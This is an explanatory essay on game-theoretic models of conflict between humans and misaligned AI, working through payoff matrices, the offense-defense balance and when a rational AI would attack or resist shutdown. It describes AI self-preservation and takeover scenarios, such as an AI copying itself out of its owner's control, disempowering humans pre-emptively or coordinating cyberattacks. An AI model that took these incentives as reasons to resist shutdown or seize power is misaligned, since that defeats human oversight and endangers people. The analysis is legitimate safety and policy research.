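# Offense-defense balance and attack incentives in game models of conflict between humans and AI

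## What is being modeled when humans and AI are put in a conflict game?

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what someone else chooses. Military strategists began using it in the 1950s to think about nuclear war. A handful of researchers now apply it to a hypothetical all-out conflict between humanity and misaligned AI systems, meaning systems whose goals humans do not share. They ask when a rational AI would try to take power from humans, and when rational humans would act first to stop it. Their models usually have only two sides with two options each, so the results depend almost entirely on what counts as an attack and how each side ranks the possible outcomes.

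### Two caps, and four letters

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry illustrates most of the theory a reader needs with a story about two people, Bill and Rose. Bill has a blue cap and would rather have a red one, while Rose has a red cap and would rather have a blue one. Both prefer two caps to one, and any cap to none. Each must either keep their cap or give it to the other, without knowing what the other will do. Bill and Rose are the players, "keep" and "give" are their moves, and a player's payoff is a number that represents how much that player wants the result.

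If Rose gives Bill her red cap, he has two caps if he keeps his blue one and only the red one if he gives his away. If Rose keeps her cap, Bill has his blue cap if he keeps it and no cap if he gives it away. Keeping is better for Bill whatever Rose does, which makes it a dominant strategy. Rose has the same dominant strategy, so both keep the cap they like less, although they would both be better off swapping.

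Keep-and-keep is also a Nash equilibrium, a pair of moves from which neither player gains by changing alone. The swap is not an equilibrium, because either player could do better by accepting a cap and giving nothing in return. An equilibrium can therefore be a poor result for every player. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who studied such puzzles at the RAND Corporation in 1950, apparently saw their puzzle as evidence against treating equilibria as the natural solutions of games.

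When each player can choose attack or peace, four letters stand for the payoffs one player can get. T, the temptation, is the payoff for attacking a peaceful opponent. R, the reward, is the payoff for mutual peace, and P, the punishment, is the payoff for mutual attack. S, the sucker's payoff, is the payoff for staying peaceful while the other player attacks. For Bill, T is two caps, R is the red cap, P is the blue cap and S is no cap, and he prefers them in that order. A game with T > R > P > S is called a prisoner's dilemma, after a story in which two arrested robbers each do better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had both kept quiet.

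A player would attack someone peaceful if T exceeds R, and would rather fight than be a passive victim if P exceeds S. Both are true in a prisoner's dilemma, so a player has offensive as well as defensive reasons to defect, as Jervis (1978) put it in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*.

Without the offensive reason to attack, the game becomes a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together but either can catch a hare alone. R is now the best payoff, so peace is the best reply to peace, but P is still higher than S, so attack remains the best reply to attack. The game therefore has two equilibria, and both players prefer peace but may not reach it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a shared stag is worth 4 to each hunter, a hare is worth 3, and hunting stag alone is worth 0. A hunter who thinks the partner is equally likely to hunt either animal expects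 an average of 2 from hunting stag and 3 from hunting hare. Hunting hare is therefore the risk-dominant equilibrium. In general, mutual attack is risk-dominant when T + P exceeds R + S.

Chicken keeps the temptation but reverses the other comparison, so the order is T > R > S > P. *Social Dilemmas*, an online text, gives the example of a busy parent whom the school has asked for party refreshments. The parent would most like someone else to bring them, would next choose to share the job, and would do all of it if necessary, because the worst outcome is no party. Between armed opponents, this order means that each player would rather yield to an attack than fight back, but has a reason to appear unwilling to yield.

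| Game | Order of payoffs | Best reply to peace | Best reply to attack | Equilibria in single moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Attack | Attack | Both attack |
| Stag hunt | R above T and P; P above S | Peace | Attack | Both peaceful, or both attack |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | Attack | Peace | One attacks, the other yields |

The games also differ in how much a player has to know. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player only needs to know its own payoffs, because attacking is better whatever the opponent does. In a stag hunt or chicken, the best move depends on what the player expects the other side to do, which depends in turn on what the other side expects of the player.

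### Which AI systems could be players

A conflict game applies only to an AI with certain features. The fullest list is in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026), a *Virginia Law Review* article by a law professor and a philosopher. The AI must have goals that conflict with human goals, be able to reason strategically, and be at least moderately powerful.

They use "goal" to mean only that a system's actions tend to bring about some states of the world rather than others. A system can have a goal in this sense without consciousness or malice. They expect AI goals to diverge from human ones because developers do not write goals into a modern AI directly. Developers instead reward behavior during training, and many different goals can fit the same pattern of reward. In one well-known case, engineers rewarded an AI for hitting targets along the course of a boat-racing video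 game. It learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same few targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

Differing goals lead to conflict partly because both sides need resources. The stronger reason is that humans will want to replace an AI whose goals they dislike, and an AI that no longer runs cannot achieve its goals. Salib and Goldstein add that perfect alignment would not remove every such conflict, because two groups of humans hostile to each other could each build an AI loyal to its own side.

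Strategic reasoning is the ability to anticipate what others will decide and to plan around it. A capable, misaligned AI with this ability might foresee an attempt to switch it off and copy itself across the internet beforehand. Without it, the AI would not foresee the attempt and might be easy to switch off. The situation is a game only if the AI can reason strategically; otherwise, humans face the engineering problem of controlling a dangerous machine.

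The third condition most limits what can be learned from the models. Salib and Goldstein sort AI systems by power. Humans can reliably control a low-power system, however badly its goals clash with theirs. Their example is GPT-4, which its owner could turn off instantly. A high-power system could reliably overpower humanity. It might need nothing from humans and face no danger in attacking them, so no change in the law would give it a reason to hold back. Moderate-power systems occupy a wide band between the two, roughly human-level "with large error bars in both directions". An AI in that band has some chance of escaping human control and some chance of losing everything in the attempt, so it has to weigh whether to try.

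Writing alone in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), Goldstein draws much the same boundary. Goldstein points out that the stronger side loses less by fighting as the gap in power widens, so an AI far more powerful than humans would need no strategy to fight them, just as a person needs none to tread on an ant-hill. That is a good reason to leave such an AI out of the model, but it doesn't show that one is impossible, and a peace that rests on both sides' fear of losing would not restrain it.

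### What "attack" and "ignore" mean

Salib and Goldstein give each side two moves, attack and ignore. A human attack is anything humans might do to keep the AI from pursuing its goals, and the paper's examples are shutdown, retraining and total control. An AI attack is any strategy that might stop humans from pursuing their own goals. A side that ignores the other makes no such attempt and goes about its own business. To ignore a misaligned AI, humans must therefore let it run and use resources for ends they do not share. An AI that ignores humans leaves them alone but does not necessarily work for them.

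In a game where payoffs measure only a player's progress toward its goals, shutting down an AI counts as an attack, even though software companies retire old products all the time. An AI that humans have switched off makes no progress, and a retrained one works toward something else. Total control has nearly the same effect, because the AI then spends all its time on its owner's purposes.

The company has an ordinary commercial motive. Salib and Goldstein compare an AI whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40 percent to a replacement whose goals overlap by 80 percent. The owner will want the replacement, and any computing time the old system spends on its own goals is a loss to the owner. The law lets the owner modify, limit or destroy an AI like any other software. Salib and Goldstein call this legal position the state of nature, the philosophers' term for life without government, because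 AIs in it have neither rights nor duties.

They also assume that any attack is all-out, with each side playing "for all the marbles" and the winner gaining control of everything that survives. The reason is that a limited attack would leave the opponent with both the means and a new motive to retaliate. If an AI killed one chief executive to prevent its own shutdown and then stopped, a much broader coalition of humans would come after it. If humans disabled a misaligned AI only temporarily, they should expect it to regroup and strike back. An attacker therefore does better to disempower the other side permanently.

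Salib and Goldstein concede in a footnote that one could dispute this assumption by doubting that either side can threaten a devastating second strike. If the victim of a small attack can't retaliate hard, the attacker has less need to make the attack large. The assumption also excludes some likely behavior from the two-move game. For example, a company might halve a suspect AI's computing budget, which is more than ignoring the AI but much less than attacking it.

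### Why each side is a single player

The matrix has one player called "humans" and another called "AIs", although there are eight billion humans and there may be many AIs. Salib and Goldstein take this convention from studies of war, which treat a whole state as one decision-maker with one set of payoffs. They use law to justify treating humans as a single player. An AI's owner makes the first decision about it, but if the AI resists, courts, police and perhaps soldiers will by default side with the owner. An AI that expects this has to consider everyone who might intervene, possibly all of humanity.

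They suggest that treating the AI side as a single actor may be accurate rather than a simplification. A developer can copy one system millions of times, and if the copies have identical goals and can coordinate, they behave as one actor. The first highly capable AI might also draw investment away from rivals.

Goldstein considers how AIs that are not copies of one another might act together. They might pool money through digital currencies, agree on goals through online polls, and punish defectors with cyberattacks. They could start with a strike against companies that use AI workers and eventually form a government. They could also wage war without one, since most wars today are civil wars, which loosely organized guerrillas can fight. Goldstein thinks the structure of the game matters more than the makeup of the players, though rival companies and rival states are an obvious reason to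 doubt this.

### From surprise attack to the off-switch

The approach came out of the Cold War. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958), working at RAND, examined whether two rational players, each afraid of what the other fears, could turn a small initial chance of attack into a large one.

Twenty years later Jervis used the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma to describe states with no authority above them. The central idea was the security dilemma, in which many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. To show that officials rank outcomes this way, Jervis quoted a British army memorandum of 1903 on railways near the Persian-Afghan border. The memorandum compared what would follow if only Britain built a line, if only Russia did, and if both did, and it favored building. It did not mention the possibility that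 neither would build, which is R in the letters used above.

The political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell later focused on bargaining. War destroys things that both sides want, so they asked why two rational opponents would fail to settle.

Three recent models apply this work to AI. Salib and Goldstein use a one-shot game with a payoff matrix, in which humans and AIs simultaneously choose to attack or ignore each other. They say that the relationship between the payoffs matters, not their exact values. They acknowledge that others could model the same situation as a stag hunt or as chicken.

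Following Fearon and Powell, Goldstein replaces the matrix with a pot of resources. The two sides either agree on a division or fight for the whole pot. A side that attacks wins with probability w, and the war destroys a share d of the pot whoever wins. The two sides can therefore make a deal, which is not an option in the matrix. Goldstein also uses "war" to mean large-scale, sustained violence, so a company that quietly deletes a misaligned model has attacked it in the matrix but has not gone to war in Goldstein's sense.

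The remaining model begins with a single decision-maker. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, describes an AI that collects a fixed reward in every period it keeps running. In each period, humans may shut it down for good with probability h. The AI can instead take over, which brings a one-time loss but permanently removes the risk of shutdown. A discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the AI values later rewards compared with immediate ones. Saklakov first treats humans as a fixed hazard, and only later considers a human authority that reasons about the AI in return.

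*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, is an earlier model of switching off a machine. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide whether to switch it off. The robot is unsure how good its action would be, but it and the human receive the same payoff, so their interests don't conflict. Saklakov's misaligned AI, by contrast, cares only about its own stream of reward. Saklakov also assumes that a takeover always succeeds, which makes this AI more powerful than the moderately powerful AIs that Salib and Goldstein limit themselves to.

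## How does the standard payoff matrix price an attack?

Salib and Goldstein describe the state of nature with a payoff matrix that contains only four different numbers. In each cell below, the humans' payoff comes first and the AI's second.

| | AI attacks | AI ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| Humans ignore | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Humans and the AI face the same payoffs. If one side attacks and the other ignores it, the attacker gets 5,000 (T) and the other side gets 0 (S). Each side gets 3,000 if both ignore each other (R) and 1,000 if both attack (P). Attacking therefore gives a side 2,000 more than ignoring if its opponent ignores it, and 1,000 more if its opponent attacks, so attack is the dominant strategy for both.

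Mutual attack is also the only Nash equilibrium. If its opponent is peaceful, a side gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring the opponent. If its opponent attacks, it gets 1,000 by attacking and 0 by ignoring the opponent. Each side therefore does better by attacking whatever the other does, which also rules out any equilibrium where a player chooses between the two at random.

Trust doesn't remove the incentive to attack either, as a calculation not in the article shows. Suppose humans are 90 percent sure that the AI will leave them alone. Attack is then worth 4,600 to them on average and peace 2,700, a difference of 1,900. If they are only 10 percent sure, the difference shrinks to 1,100. With these payoffs, a side gains more from attacking the more confident it is that the other is peaceful. The players would therefore attack even without the mutual fear that led Schelling's players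 to strike.

The two sides' payoffs total 6,000 in peace, 5,000 after a one-sided attack and 2,000 after a mutual one. Mutual attack has the lowest total, but each player does worst by staying peaceful while the other attacks, which brings 0 instead of the 1,000 from mutual attack. Salib and Goldstein call mutual conflict "the worst possible result for everyone involved", which is true of the total but not of each player. If it were true of each player, a player under attack would do better to stay peaceful, and the game would be chicken.

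Four assumptions produce the numbers:

| Assumption | Where it enters the matrix |
|---|---|
| A successful attack gains resources | T is above R: 5,000 against 3,000 |
| Attacks destroy value | The total falls from 6,000 to 5,000 after a one-sided attack and to 2,000 after a mutual one |
| Offense has the advantage | P is above S: 1,000 against 0 |
| Mutual attack destroys more than a one-sided attack | A total of 2,000 against 5,000 |

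### What each side hopes to gain

In *44*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP (Filan, 2025), Salib described peace in the simple model as dividing a fixed amount of stuff. The two sides might split everything in half and go their separate ways, with the AI perhaps taking Jupiter. In the matrix, each half is worth 3,000. An attacker that tries to take the other half as well ends up with 5,000, because the attack destroys some of the total.

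On the human side, the wish for the other half begins with the company that owns the AI, which Salib and Goldstein assume wants all the value its system can produce. A human employee can pursue an unusual hobby after work and pay for it out of wages, but the company owns all of a misaligned AI's time and earnings. The AI's private projects therefore come at the company's expense, and the loss grows as the AI's labor becomes more valuable. The AI might also actively harm the company by trying to escape to a competitor in exchange for computing resources and a little freedom, or by manipulating the company into projects that serve the AI's goals.

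The company would get most of the benefit of shutting such a system down but bear only part of the danger, since an AI that fought back might attack anyone who could intervene. Salib told Filan that the law lets the payoffs of one person, Sam Altman of OpenAI, roughly determine what all humans do.

The human half of the matrix has a weakness, because the numbers are supposed to be humanity's payoffs but are based on the company's motive. If most of the damage from a war would fall on other people, the company could gain from an attack that made humans as a whole worse off. Because courts and police back owners, everyone might be drawn into the company's fight, but that doesn't mean everyone would gain from starting it.

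The AI has the same motive in reverse. Salib and Goldstein point out that human activity wastes resources when judged by the AI's goals. A company would rather give its computers to a better-aligned system, while the misaligned AI would rather have them for itself. This gives the AI a reason to attack even humans who would never interfere with it, which is why T exceeds R.

The AI also has a separate, defensive motive to avoid being replaced, which affects whether P exceeds S. By resisting shutdown or retraining, it keeps some chance of achieving its goals. In the interview with Filan, Salib said that an AI might at first think only of copying itself out of the company's reach. But if it expected the legal system to side with the company once humans caught it, it would have a reason to go further and disempower humans first.

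Salib and Goldstein argue that threats of legal punishment would not change an AI's incentive to attack. An AI in the state of nature already expects humans to shut it down if they can, so a fine or a criminal penalty adds nothing to what it stands to lose. They cite an old point from the economics of crime, that a further penalty cannot deter someone who already faces execution.

### What an attack costs

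Salib and Goldstein count three ways an attack can reduce the attacker's payoff. The attacker has to spend resources on weapons. The fighting may cause collateral damage, including to the things the attacker hoped to seize. And a counterattack may harm or destroy the attacker. Salib added in conversation with Filan that an attacker could win and still lose so much that it would have done better not to fight.

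In a one-sided attack, the attacker gains 2,000 and the victim loses 3,000, so the attack destroys 1,000, or a sixth of their combined peacetime payoff. A mutual attack destroys 4,000, or two-thirds. Salib and Goldstein expect a mutual attack to be more destructive because collateral damage and the risk of destruction are greater once a party has invested in offensive force.

The extra destruction from mutual attack makes the game's outcome worse but does not cause it. Suppose, for illustration, that each side's payoff from mutual attack were 2,900 instead of 1,000. The total would be 5,800, so a mutual attack would destroy less than a one-sided one. Attack would still be dominant, since it yields 5,000 rather than 3,000 if the other side is peaceful, and 2,900 rather than 0 if the other side attacks. The game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but it would matter little because each side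 would be only 100 worse off than under peace.

A bigger difficulty is that the matrix has no separate entry for any of the costs. Each payoff is a single number that combines the chance of winning, the size of the prize and the damage done. Very different wars can therefore have the same payoff. Here are three invented ones that would each give both sides 1,000 on average:

- The war destroys two-thirds of the original 6,000, and each side has an even chance of taking the 2,000 that is left.
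- The war destroys only a third, leaving 4,000, but each side has just a one-in-four chance of taking it. Half the time, both sides are ruined and neither gets anything.
- Neither side wins, and each is certain to keep 1,000.

The second war has an even chance of leaving nobody alive to collect the prize, while both players are sure to survive the third. Someone trying to prevent or prepare for the war would want to know which one the 1,000 represents.

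The same problem affects the 5,000 for attacking a peaceful opponent, and here it conflicts with the list of costs. If an attack can fail, the victim sometimes keeps something, so its average payoff should be more than 0, but the matrix gives it exactly 0. If 0 means having nothing, the natural reading is that a one-sided attack always succeeds and destroys 1,000. The risk of defeat then matters only when both sides attack, even though a moderately powerful AI, by definition, cannot be sure of beating humans.

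The chance that an attack fails can change the order of the payoffs. Suppose an attack on a peaceful opponent wins 5,000 if it succeeds and leaves the attacker with nothing if it fails. With a 60 percent chance of success, the attack is worth 3,000 on average, the same as peace. With any lower chance, it is worth less than peace. So whether T exceeds R depends on how likely an attack is to succeed, which the matrix does not show.

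### What it means for offense to have the advantage

For Salib and Goldstein, offense has an advantage when a side does better as the attacker than as a victim who has to defend itself. Two comparisons fit that description. The first is between the two sides in a one-sided attack, where the attacker gets 5,000 and the victim gets 0. The article's appendix uses "offense-defense balance" in this sense, for the large gap between a player who attacks and an opponent who does not. The second is between two replies to an attack, where fighting back brings 1,000 and staying peaceful brings 0.

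The equilibrium depends on which reply gives each side the higher payoff, so a large gap between the attacker's and the victim's payoffs does not determine it. A surprise attack might be very profitable, while a war between two attackers might be so ruinous that the victim would do better to give in. Offense would then have a great advantage as the appendix defines it, but attacking would not be a dominant strategy.

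It is also unclear what a victim can do. *Ignore* means making no attempt to disempower the other side, which seems to allow locks, backups and guards, but a payoff of 0 implies that none of these saves anything. The victim also can't wait and retaliate. *From Conflict to Coexistence*, a draft essay that builds on the model, explains that this is because both sides move at the same time, only once, and can't take the move back. It also notes that each player knows the other's payoffs.

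A payoff of 0 is a strong assumption even for war between humans. Jervis thought that the fear of being exploited drove the security dilemma more than anything else, and that international life was less violent than it might be because states are harder to kill than people. A state that can survive a surprise attack can wait to see what its rival does. Salib and Goldstein's matrix assumes that humanity as a whole is as easy to kill as one person.

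### Does only the order of the payoffs matter?

Salib and Goldstein write that the outcome depends on the relationship between their numbers, not on the exact values. That is correct for a game played once by rational players. Jervis, whose work they cite as a model for their assumptions, used matrices that show only how each player ranks the four outcomes. Attack would still be dominant if T were 3,001, R were 3,000, P were 1 and S were 0. Each side would then give up almost everything it had in peace because attacking yielded one unit more whatever the other side did.

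As that extreme case shows, a ranking omits how much better one outcome is than another. If attacking yields 2,000 more than peace, a player can misjudge the payoffs by several hundred and still be right to attack, but if it yields only one unit more, the smallest error could reverse the ranking. Nobody can estimate the value of a war between humans and AI that precisely. A ranking also doesn't justify adding the two sides' payoffs. Adding 3,000 for humans to 3,000 for an AI requires a unit that measures both sides' success. Shares of a stock of resources could provide one, but progress toward two unrelated goals could not. The ranking does show that each side prefers mutual peace to mutual attack.

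The matrix also gives humans and the AI equal payoffs, which seems harmless. Salib and Goldstein mention in a footnote that humans start with more resources, which might lower the AI's payoff when humans attack it and it stays peaceful. That change would only give the AI more reason to fight back. In a variant in *From Conflict to Coexistence*, humans would rather leave a peaceful AI alone than attack it, but the AI still does better by attacking. Humans can predict this, so they attack too. War follows even if attacking is the dominant strategy for only one side, provided the other would rather fight than submit.

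The split of resources in peace matters more. Humans now own all the computers, so a peace that gave a misaligned AI half of everything would be an enormous concession. Suppose instead, as an illustration that isn't in the article, that peace left humans with 5,500 and the AI with 500, and that the other payoffs stayed the same. Humans would no longer want to attack a peaceful AI, because they would have more to lose than to gain. The AI would still attack and humans would still fight back, so each would again end up with 1,000. That is far worse than peace for humans but better for the AI, so the game would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma. Salib accepted this limit when talking to Filan, saying that if a side gets more from mutual conflict than from the peaceful default, there is no dilemma, because there is no good outcome that both are missing.

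In the matrix, conflict follows from an assumed ranking of outcomes, so the ranking itself needs separate support. Salib and Goldstein call their assumptions reasonable and note that classic models of conflict between great powers look much the same. They choose the prisoner's dilemma over a stag hunt or chicken because it is a widely applicable model of life without government and the hardest of these games to escape. That difficulty is a good reason to prepare for a prisoner's dilemma, but it is not evidence that humans and AIs will be in one.

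The sizes of the payoffs also matter to anyone trying to change the outcome. Jervis argued that cooperation becomes more likely as the payoff from peace rises, the payoff from mutual conflict falls, and players have less to gain from exploiting others and less to lose from being exploited. He cited laboratory experiments in which people played the prisoner's dilemma as support. Strictly rational players would ignore these changes in a single game unless the ranking of the payoffs changed, but they would not ignore them in a game that repeats indefinitely.

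The same dependence appears later in Salib and Goldstein's article, when they lower the payoff for a one-sided attack from 5,000 to 3,999. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but the change rules out one possible remedy, in which the law protects AIs from the worst treatment but lets humans go on exploiting them. With 5,000 to divide, humans can leave the AI 1,500, which is more than it would get from war, and keep 3,500, which is more than they would get from peace. With 3,999, leaving the AI even the 1,000 it could get by fighting would reduce the humans' share to 2,999, so they would do better to leave the AI alone. The case for trade also depends on the size of the payoffs. It takes 1,667 rounds of trade to outweigh a one-sided attack with the main payoffs, but only three with the smaller ones in the appendix.

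## How much depends on offense having the advantage?

Salib and Goldstein assume that the offense-defense balance favors offense. The concept comes from the study of war between states and describes how easy it is, or how few resources it takes, to attack successfully compared with defending successfully. Scholars disagree about what the balance compares and whether anyone can measure it. The disagreement matters because fairly small changes in an attack's odds of success and the losses it brings can turn the prisoner's dilemma into chicken, a stag hunt, or a game in which neither side has any reason to attack.

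### The price of defense and the benefit of striking first

For Jervis, offense has the advantage when conquering a rival is easier than holding on to what one has. He split this comparison into two questions. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defense to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. The second is whether, given the forces both sides already have, a state does better to strike first or to absorb the rival's attack.

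The price of defense mainly affects arms races. If defense is cheap, a state can answer a rival's buildup with a smaller one, the rival's next response is smaller still, and the race dies down. The benefit of striking first matters most in a crisis, because it gives a state that expects war a reason to start it. Jervis thought that cheap offense and an advantage to striking first often go together. Where offense is cheap, two states with equal budgets will probably buy attacking forces and be tempted to use them first.

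The benefit of striking first can differ even between branches of the same armed forces. In 1914 the generals on both sides believed that whoever moved first could disrupt the enemy's mobilization and gain a decisive lead. The admirals saw no such advantage in striking first because submarines, mines and coastal forts protected a fleet in port, so each navy prepared to defend itself.

Offense can have a great advantage without making an attack worthwhile. Jervis accepted that nobody can defend against nuclear weapons, but if each side can still retaliate after being hit, an attacker destroys itself too, and the effect is much the same as if defense were dominant. The danger returns when the weapons themselves are vulnerable, because their owner then has to use them before the enemy destroys them.

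Salib and Goldstein's assumption is about the benefit of striking first. It could be true even if defenses were cheap to build, if they failed against a surprise attack. But if the victim could still retaliate, the assumption could be false even if highly destructive weapons were cheap.

### Telling defense from offense

Jervis thought the security dilemma also depends on whether a state's rivals can tell a defensive posture from an offensive one. Salib and Goldstein cite this point in a footnote. There they credit Jervis with arguing that rational actors prefer to act offensively when conditions seem to favor offense and offensive positions look the same as defensive ones. Only the part about favoring offense appears among the assumptions of their matrix. Jervis combined the two variables into four possible worlds:

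| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Postures look alike | Peaceful states behave like aggressors, and crises easily become wars | States alarm one another, but all of them can be fairly safe |
| Postures differ | Aggression is possible, but its preparations give warning | States are safe and can see which others are peaceful |

Europe before the First World War came close to the worst of these worlds, because offense seemed strong and offensive postures looked like defensive ones. But Jervis thought most periods were closer to the world where postures look alike but defense has the advantage, because fortifications and obstacles usually make attacking harder than defending. Jervis's article, which Salib and Goldstein cite for the dangers of strong offense, therefore gives no reason to think strong offense is normal.

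Some military equipment is easy to classify as offensive or defensive. Forts can't be used to invade, while a weapon that works only by surprise is almost always meant for attack. Much other equipment is ambiguous. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish statesman at the disarmament talks between the world wars, said that whether a weapon is offensive or defensive depends on "which end of it you are looking at". Egypt needed anti-aircraft missiles, which seem purely defensive, to cover its troops when it attacked Israel in 1973.

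The same ambiguity would affect humans and a misaligned AI. An AI could protect itself from deletion by placing a copy on a computer that humans don't control, but the copy would also be a good base for an attack. Humans protect themselves by keeping the power to shut an AI down or retrain it, and in the matrix any use of that power is an attack. Some human measures do resemble forts, such as repairing software flaws or keeping power stations off the internet. These make an AI's attack less likely to succeed without stopping it from pursuing its own goals. An AI that runs on its owner's machines has fewer purely defensive options.

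### Can anyone measure the balance?

Glaser and Kaufmann's *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, published twenty years after Jervis's work, responded to criticisms that the theory had no accepted definition of the balance and that nobody could measure it. It defined the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If a defender has spent $100 million and an attacker would have to spend $300 million to win, the ratio is three. A higher ratio is better for the defender.

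This kind of definition answers part of the criticism well. Analysts can estimate the ratio before a war instead of inferring from the outcome whether offense or defense had the advantage. The definition also separates the balance from the strength of the two sides. A country with ten times its neighbor's budget might conquer the neighbor even if offense cost three times as much as defense.

Applying the ratio to AI is harder. An AI trying to disempower humans might not need territory, so an analyst would first have to decide what the attacker must take. The cost of taking it may also be unknown. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) cites a rule of thumb that an invading army must be three times as large as the defending one. There is no such rule for cyberattacks. Lohn and colleagues had earlier collected cost estimates for offensive cyber operations, and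 the highest was about a million times the lowest.

Lohn also repeats the complaint that the term is vague. People use "offense-defense balance" to mean the likelihood of attack, the money each side spends, the damage done, the power to coerce, or inconvenience, such as having to remember many passwords. These can change in different directions. For example, cheap hacking tools might give a small state more influence over a large one while making a serious attack less likely, because the two can pursue their rivalry through hacking instead. Lohn concludes that a single definition is probably neither feasible nor desirable, and prefers to ask how a new technology shifts the balance.

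Another response to the complaint is to make the concept more mathematical. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) used contest success functions, which are formulas that calculate each side's chance of winning from the two sides' investments. In simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit software flaws, extra investment by both sides helped offense when investment was low and defense when it was high. If that is right, the offense-defense balance depends on how much the two sides invest as well as on the technology.

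The complaint is strong against calling a whole technology "offense-dominant", but weaker against a claim about a defined quantity, such as the chance that a particular attack succeeds. Even a defined quantity can be hard to estimate. Jervis concluded from leaders' mistakes before both world wars that there is no simple way to tell whether offense or defense has the advantage. In 1914 most decision-makers expected a short war with fairly low losses, but trenches and machine guns gave defense an overwhelming advantage. They made this mistake even though they had seen recent wars between similar armies, and nobody has seen a war between humans and AI.

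### Odds, timing and cost

In a draft paper on wars since 1648, Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, summarized Jervis as arguing that competition becomes fiercer when offensive operations are "less costly and more effective". That phrase joins two quantities which need not move together, and the benefit of striking first is another. A conflict model has to separate all three:

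- **The attacker's chance of winning.** A very strong side might win 90 percent of the time if it attacks and 85 percent if it is the victim. It has excellent odds but little reason to hurry.
- **The first-strike advantage.** This is the gain in one's chance of winning from attacking first instead of being attacked first. A weak side might win 30 percent of the time if it attacks and 5 percent if it waits. It will probably lose either way, but it has a strong reason to move first if it thinks war is coming.
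- **The cost of attacking.** However good the odds, a victory can cost more than it gains.

Moderately powerful AI systems might often be the weak side. Such an AI would be reluctant to start a war it would probably lose, but also reluctant to wait and risk being shut down.

Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, use a model with separate terms for the attacker's advantage, θ, and the cost of war, φ. Two sides each begin with half of a resource. If only one attacks, its chance of winning everything is one-half plus θ, and its victim's is one-half minus θ. If both attack, each has an even chance. War costs each side φ, whoever starts it. For simplicity, suppose that a side's payoff is its expected share of the resource minus the cost of war, and that attacking has no other cost.

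Attacking a peaceful opponent then yields 0.5 + θ − φ, compared with 0.5 from peace, so attacking is better only if θ is greater than φ. Against an opponent who attacks, attacking yields 0.5 − φ and staying peaceful yields 0.5 − θ − φ. Attacking is better by θ, whatever the value of φ, because the losses from war occur either way. Large losses can therefore deter a side from attacking a peaceful opponent, but the same side would still attack if it expected to be attacked.

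With θ at 0.3 and φ at 0.2, attacking a peaceful opponent yields 0.6 and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If φ rises to 0.4 while the first-strike advantage stays the same, attacking yields only 0.4 and the game becomes a stag hunt.

### The matrix with different odds

Salib and Goldstein's matrix can be varied in a similar way. The calculation that follows is an illustration and does not come from their article. The two sides together still have 6,000 in peace, or 3,000 each. A one-sided attack destroys an amount c and succeeds with probability w. The winner takes everything that is left, whether it is the attacker or a victim who beat the attack off. A mutual attack still destroys 4,000, and each side expects to get half of the remaining 2,000. The four payoffs are:

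- T = w(6,000 − c)
- S = (1 − w)(6,000 − c)
- R = 3,000
- P = 1,000

The original matrix is the case where c is 1,000 and w is 1, so the attack never fails. If c stays at 1,000 and w can vary, T is 5,000w and S is 5,000(1 − w). Against a peaceful opponent, attacking is better than staying peaceful only if w is above 0.6, as before. Against an attacker, attacking is the better choice only if 5,000(1 − w) is less than 1,000, which requires w above 0.8. Attack is therefore dominant only when w is above 0.8. Between 0.6 and 0.8, each side would prefer to attack a peaceful opponent but stay peaceful if the opponent attacks.

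If a one-sided attack instead destroys 3,500, only 2,500 is left. Even an attacker that is sure to win then gets less than the 3,000 it had in peace, so peace is always the best reply to peace. Attack is still the best reply to attack if 2,500(1 − w) is less than 1,000, which requires w above 0.6.

| Destroyed by a one-sided attack | Chance that the attack succeeds | Payoff for attacking a peaceful side (T) | Payoff for staying peaceful under attack (S) | Game |
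|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Above 0.8 | Above 4,000 | Below 1,000 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1,000 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 3,000 to 4,000 | 1,000 to 2,000 | Chicken |
| 1,000 | Below 0.6 | Below 3,000 | Above 2,000 | Peace is dominant |
| 3,500 | Above 0.6 | 1,500 to 2,500 | Below 1,000 | Stag hunt |
| 3,500 | Below 0.6 | Below 1,500 | Above 1,000 | Peace is dominant |

Attack is dominant only when it is likely to succeed and does not destroy too much value. The chance of success, w, has to be above at least 0.75, and the value destroyed by a one-sided attack, c, has to be below 3,000, which is half of everything the two sides have. Less destructive attacks do not always make the dilemma more likely, though. If a one-sided attack destroyed nothing, attack would be dominant only with w above 0.83. This threshold falls to 0.75 when the attack destroys 2,000, then rises to 1 at 3,000. It falls at first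 because more destruction leaves less for a victim who holds out and wins, so the victim has less reason to stay peaceful.

The alternative matrix in Salib and Goldstein's article, where a one-sided attack yields 3,999, is near the bottom of that curve. It corresponds to an attack that always succeeds and destroys 2,001. That game would remain a prisoner's dilemma as long as attacks succeeded slightly more than three-quarters of the time.

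An 80 percent chance of success is hard for an attacker to reach. In a simple contest success function, a side's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. If the two sides spend equally, an attacker reaches 80 percent only if each dollar of attack is worth four dollars of defense. If defense had a three-to-one advantage, as in the rule of thumb for invasions, the attacker would win only one time in four.

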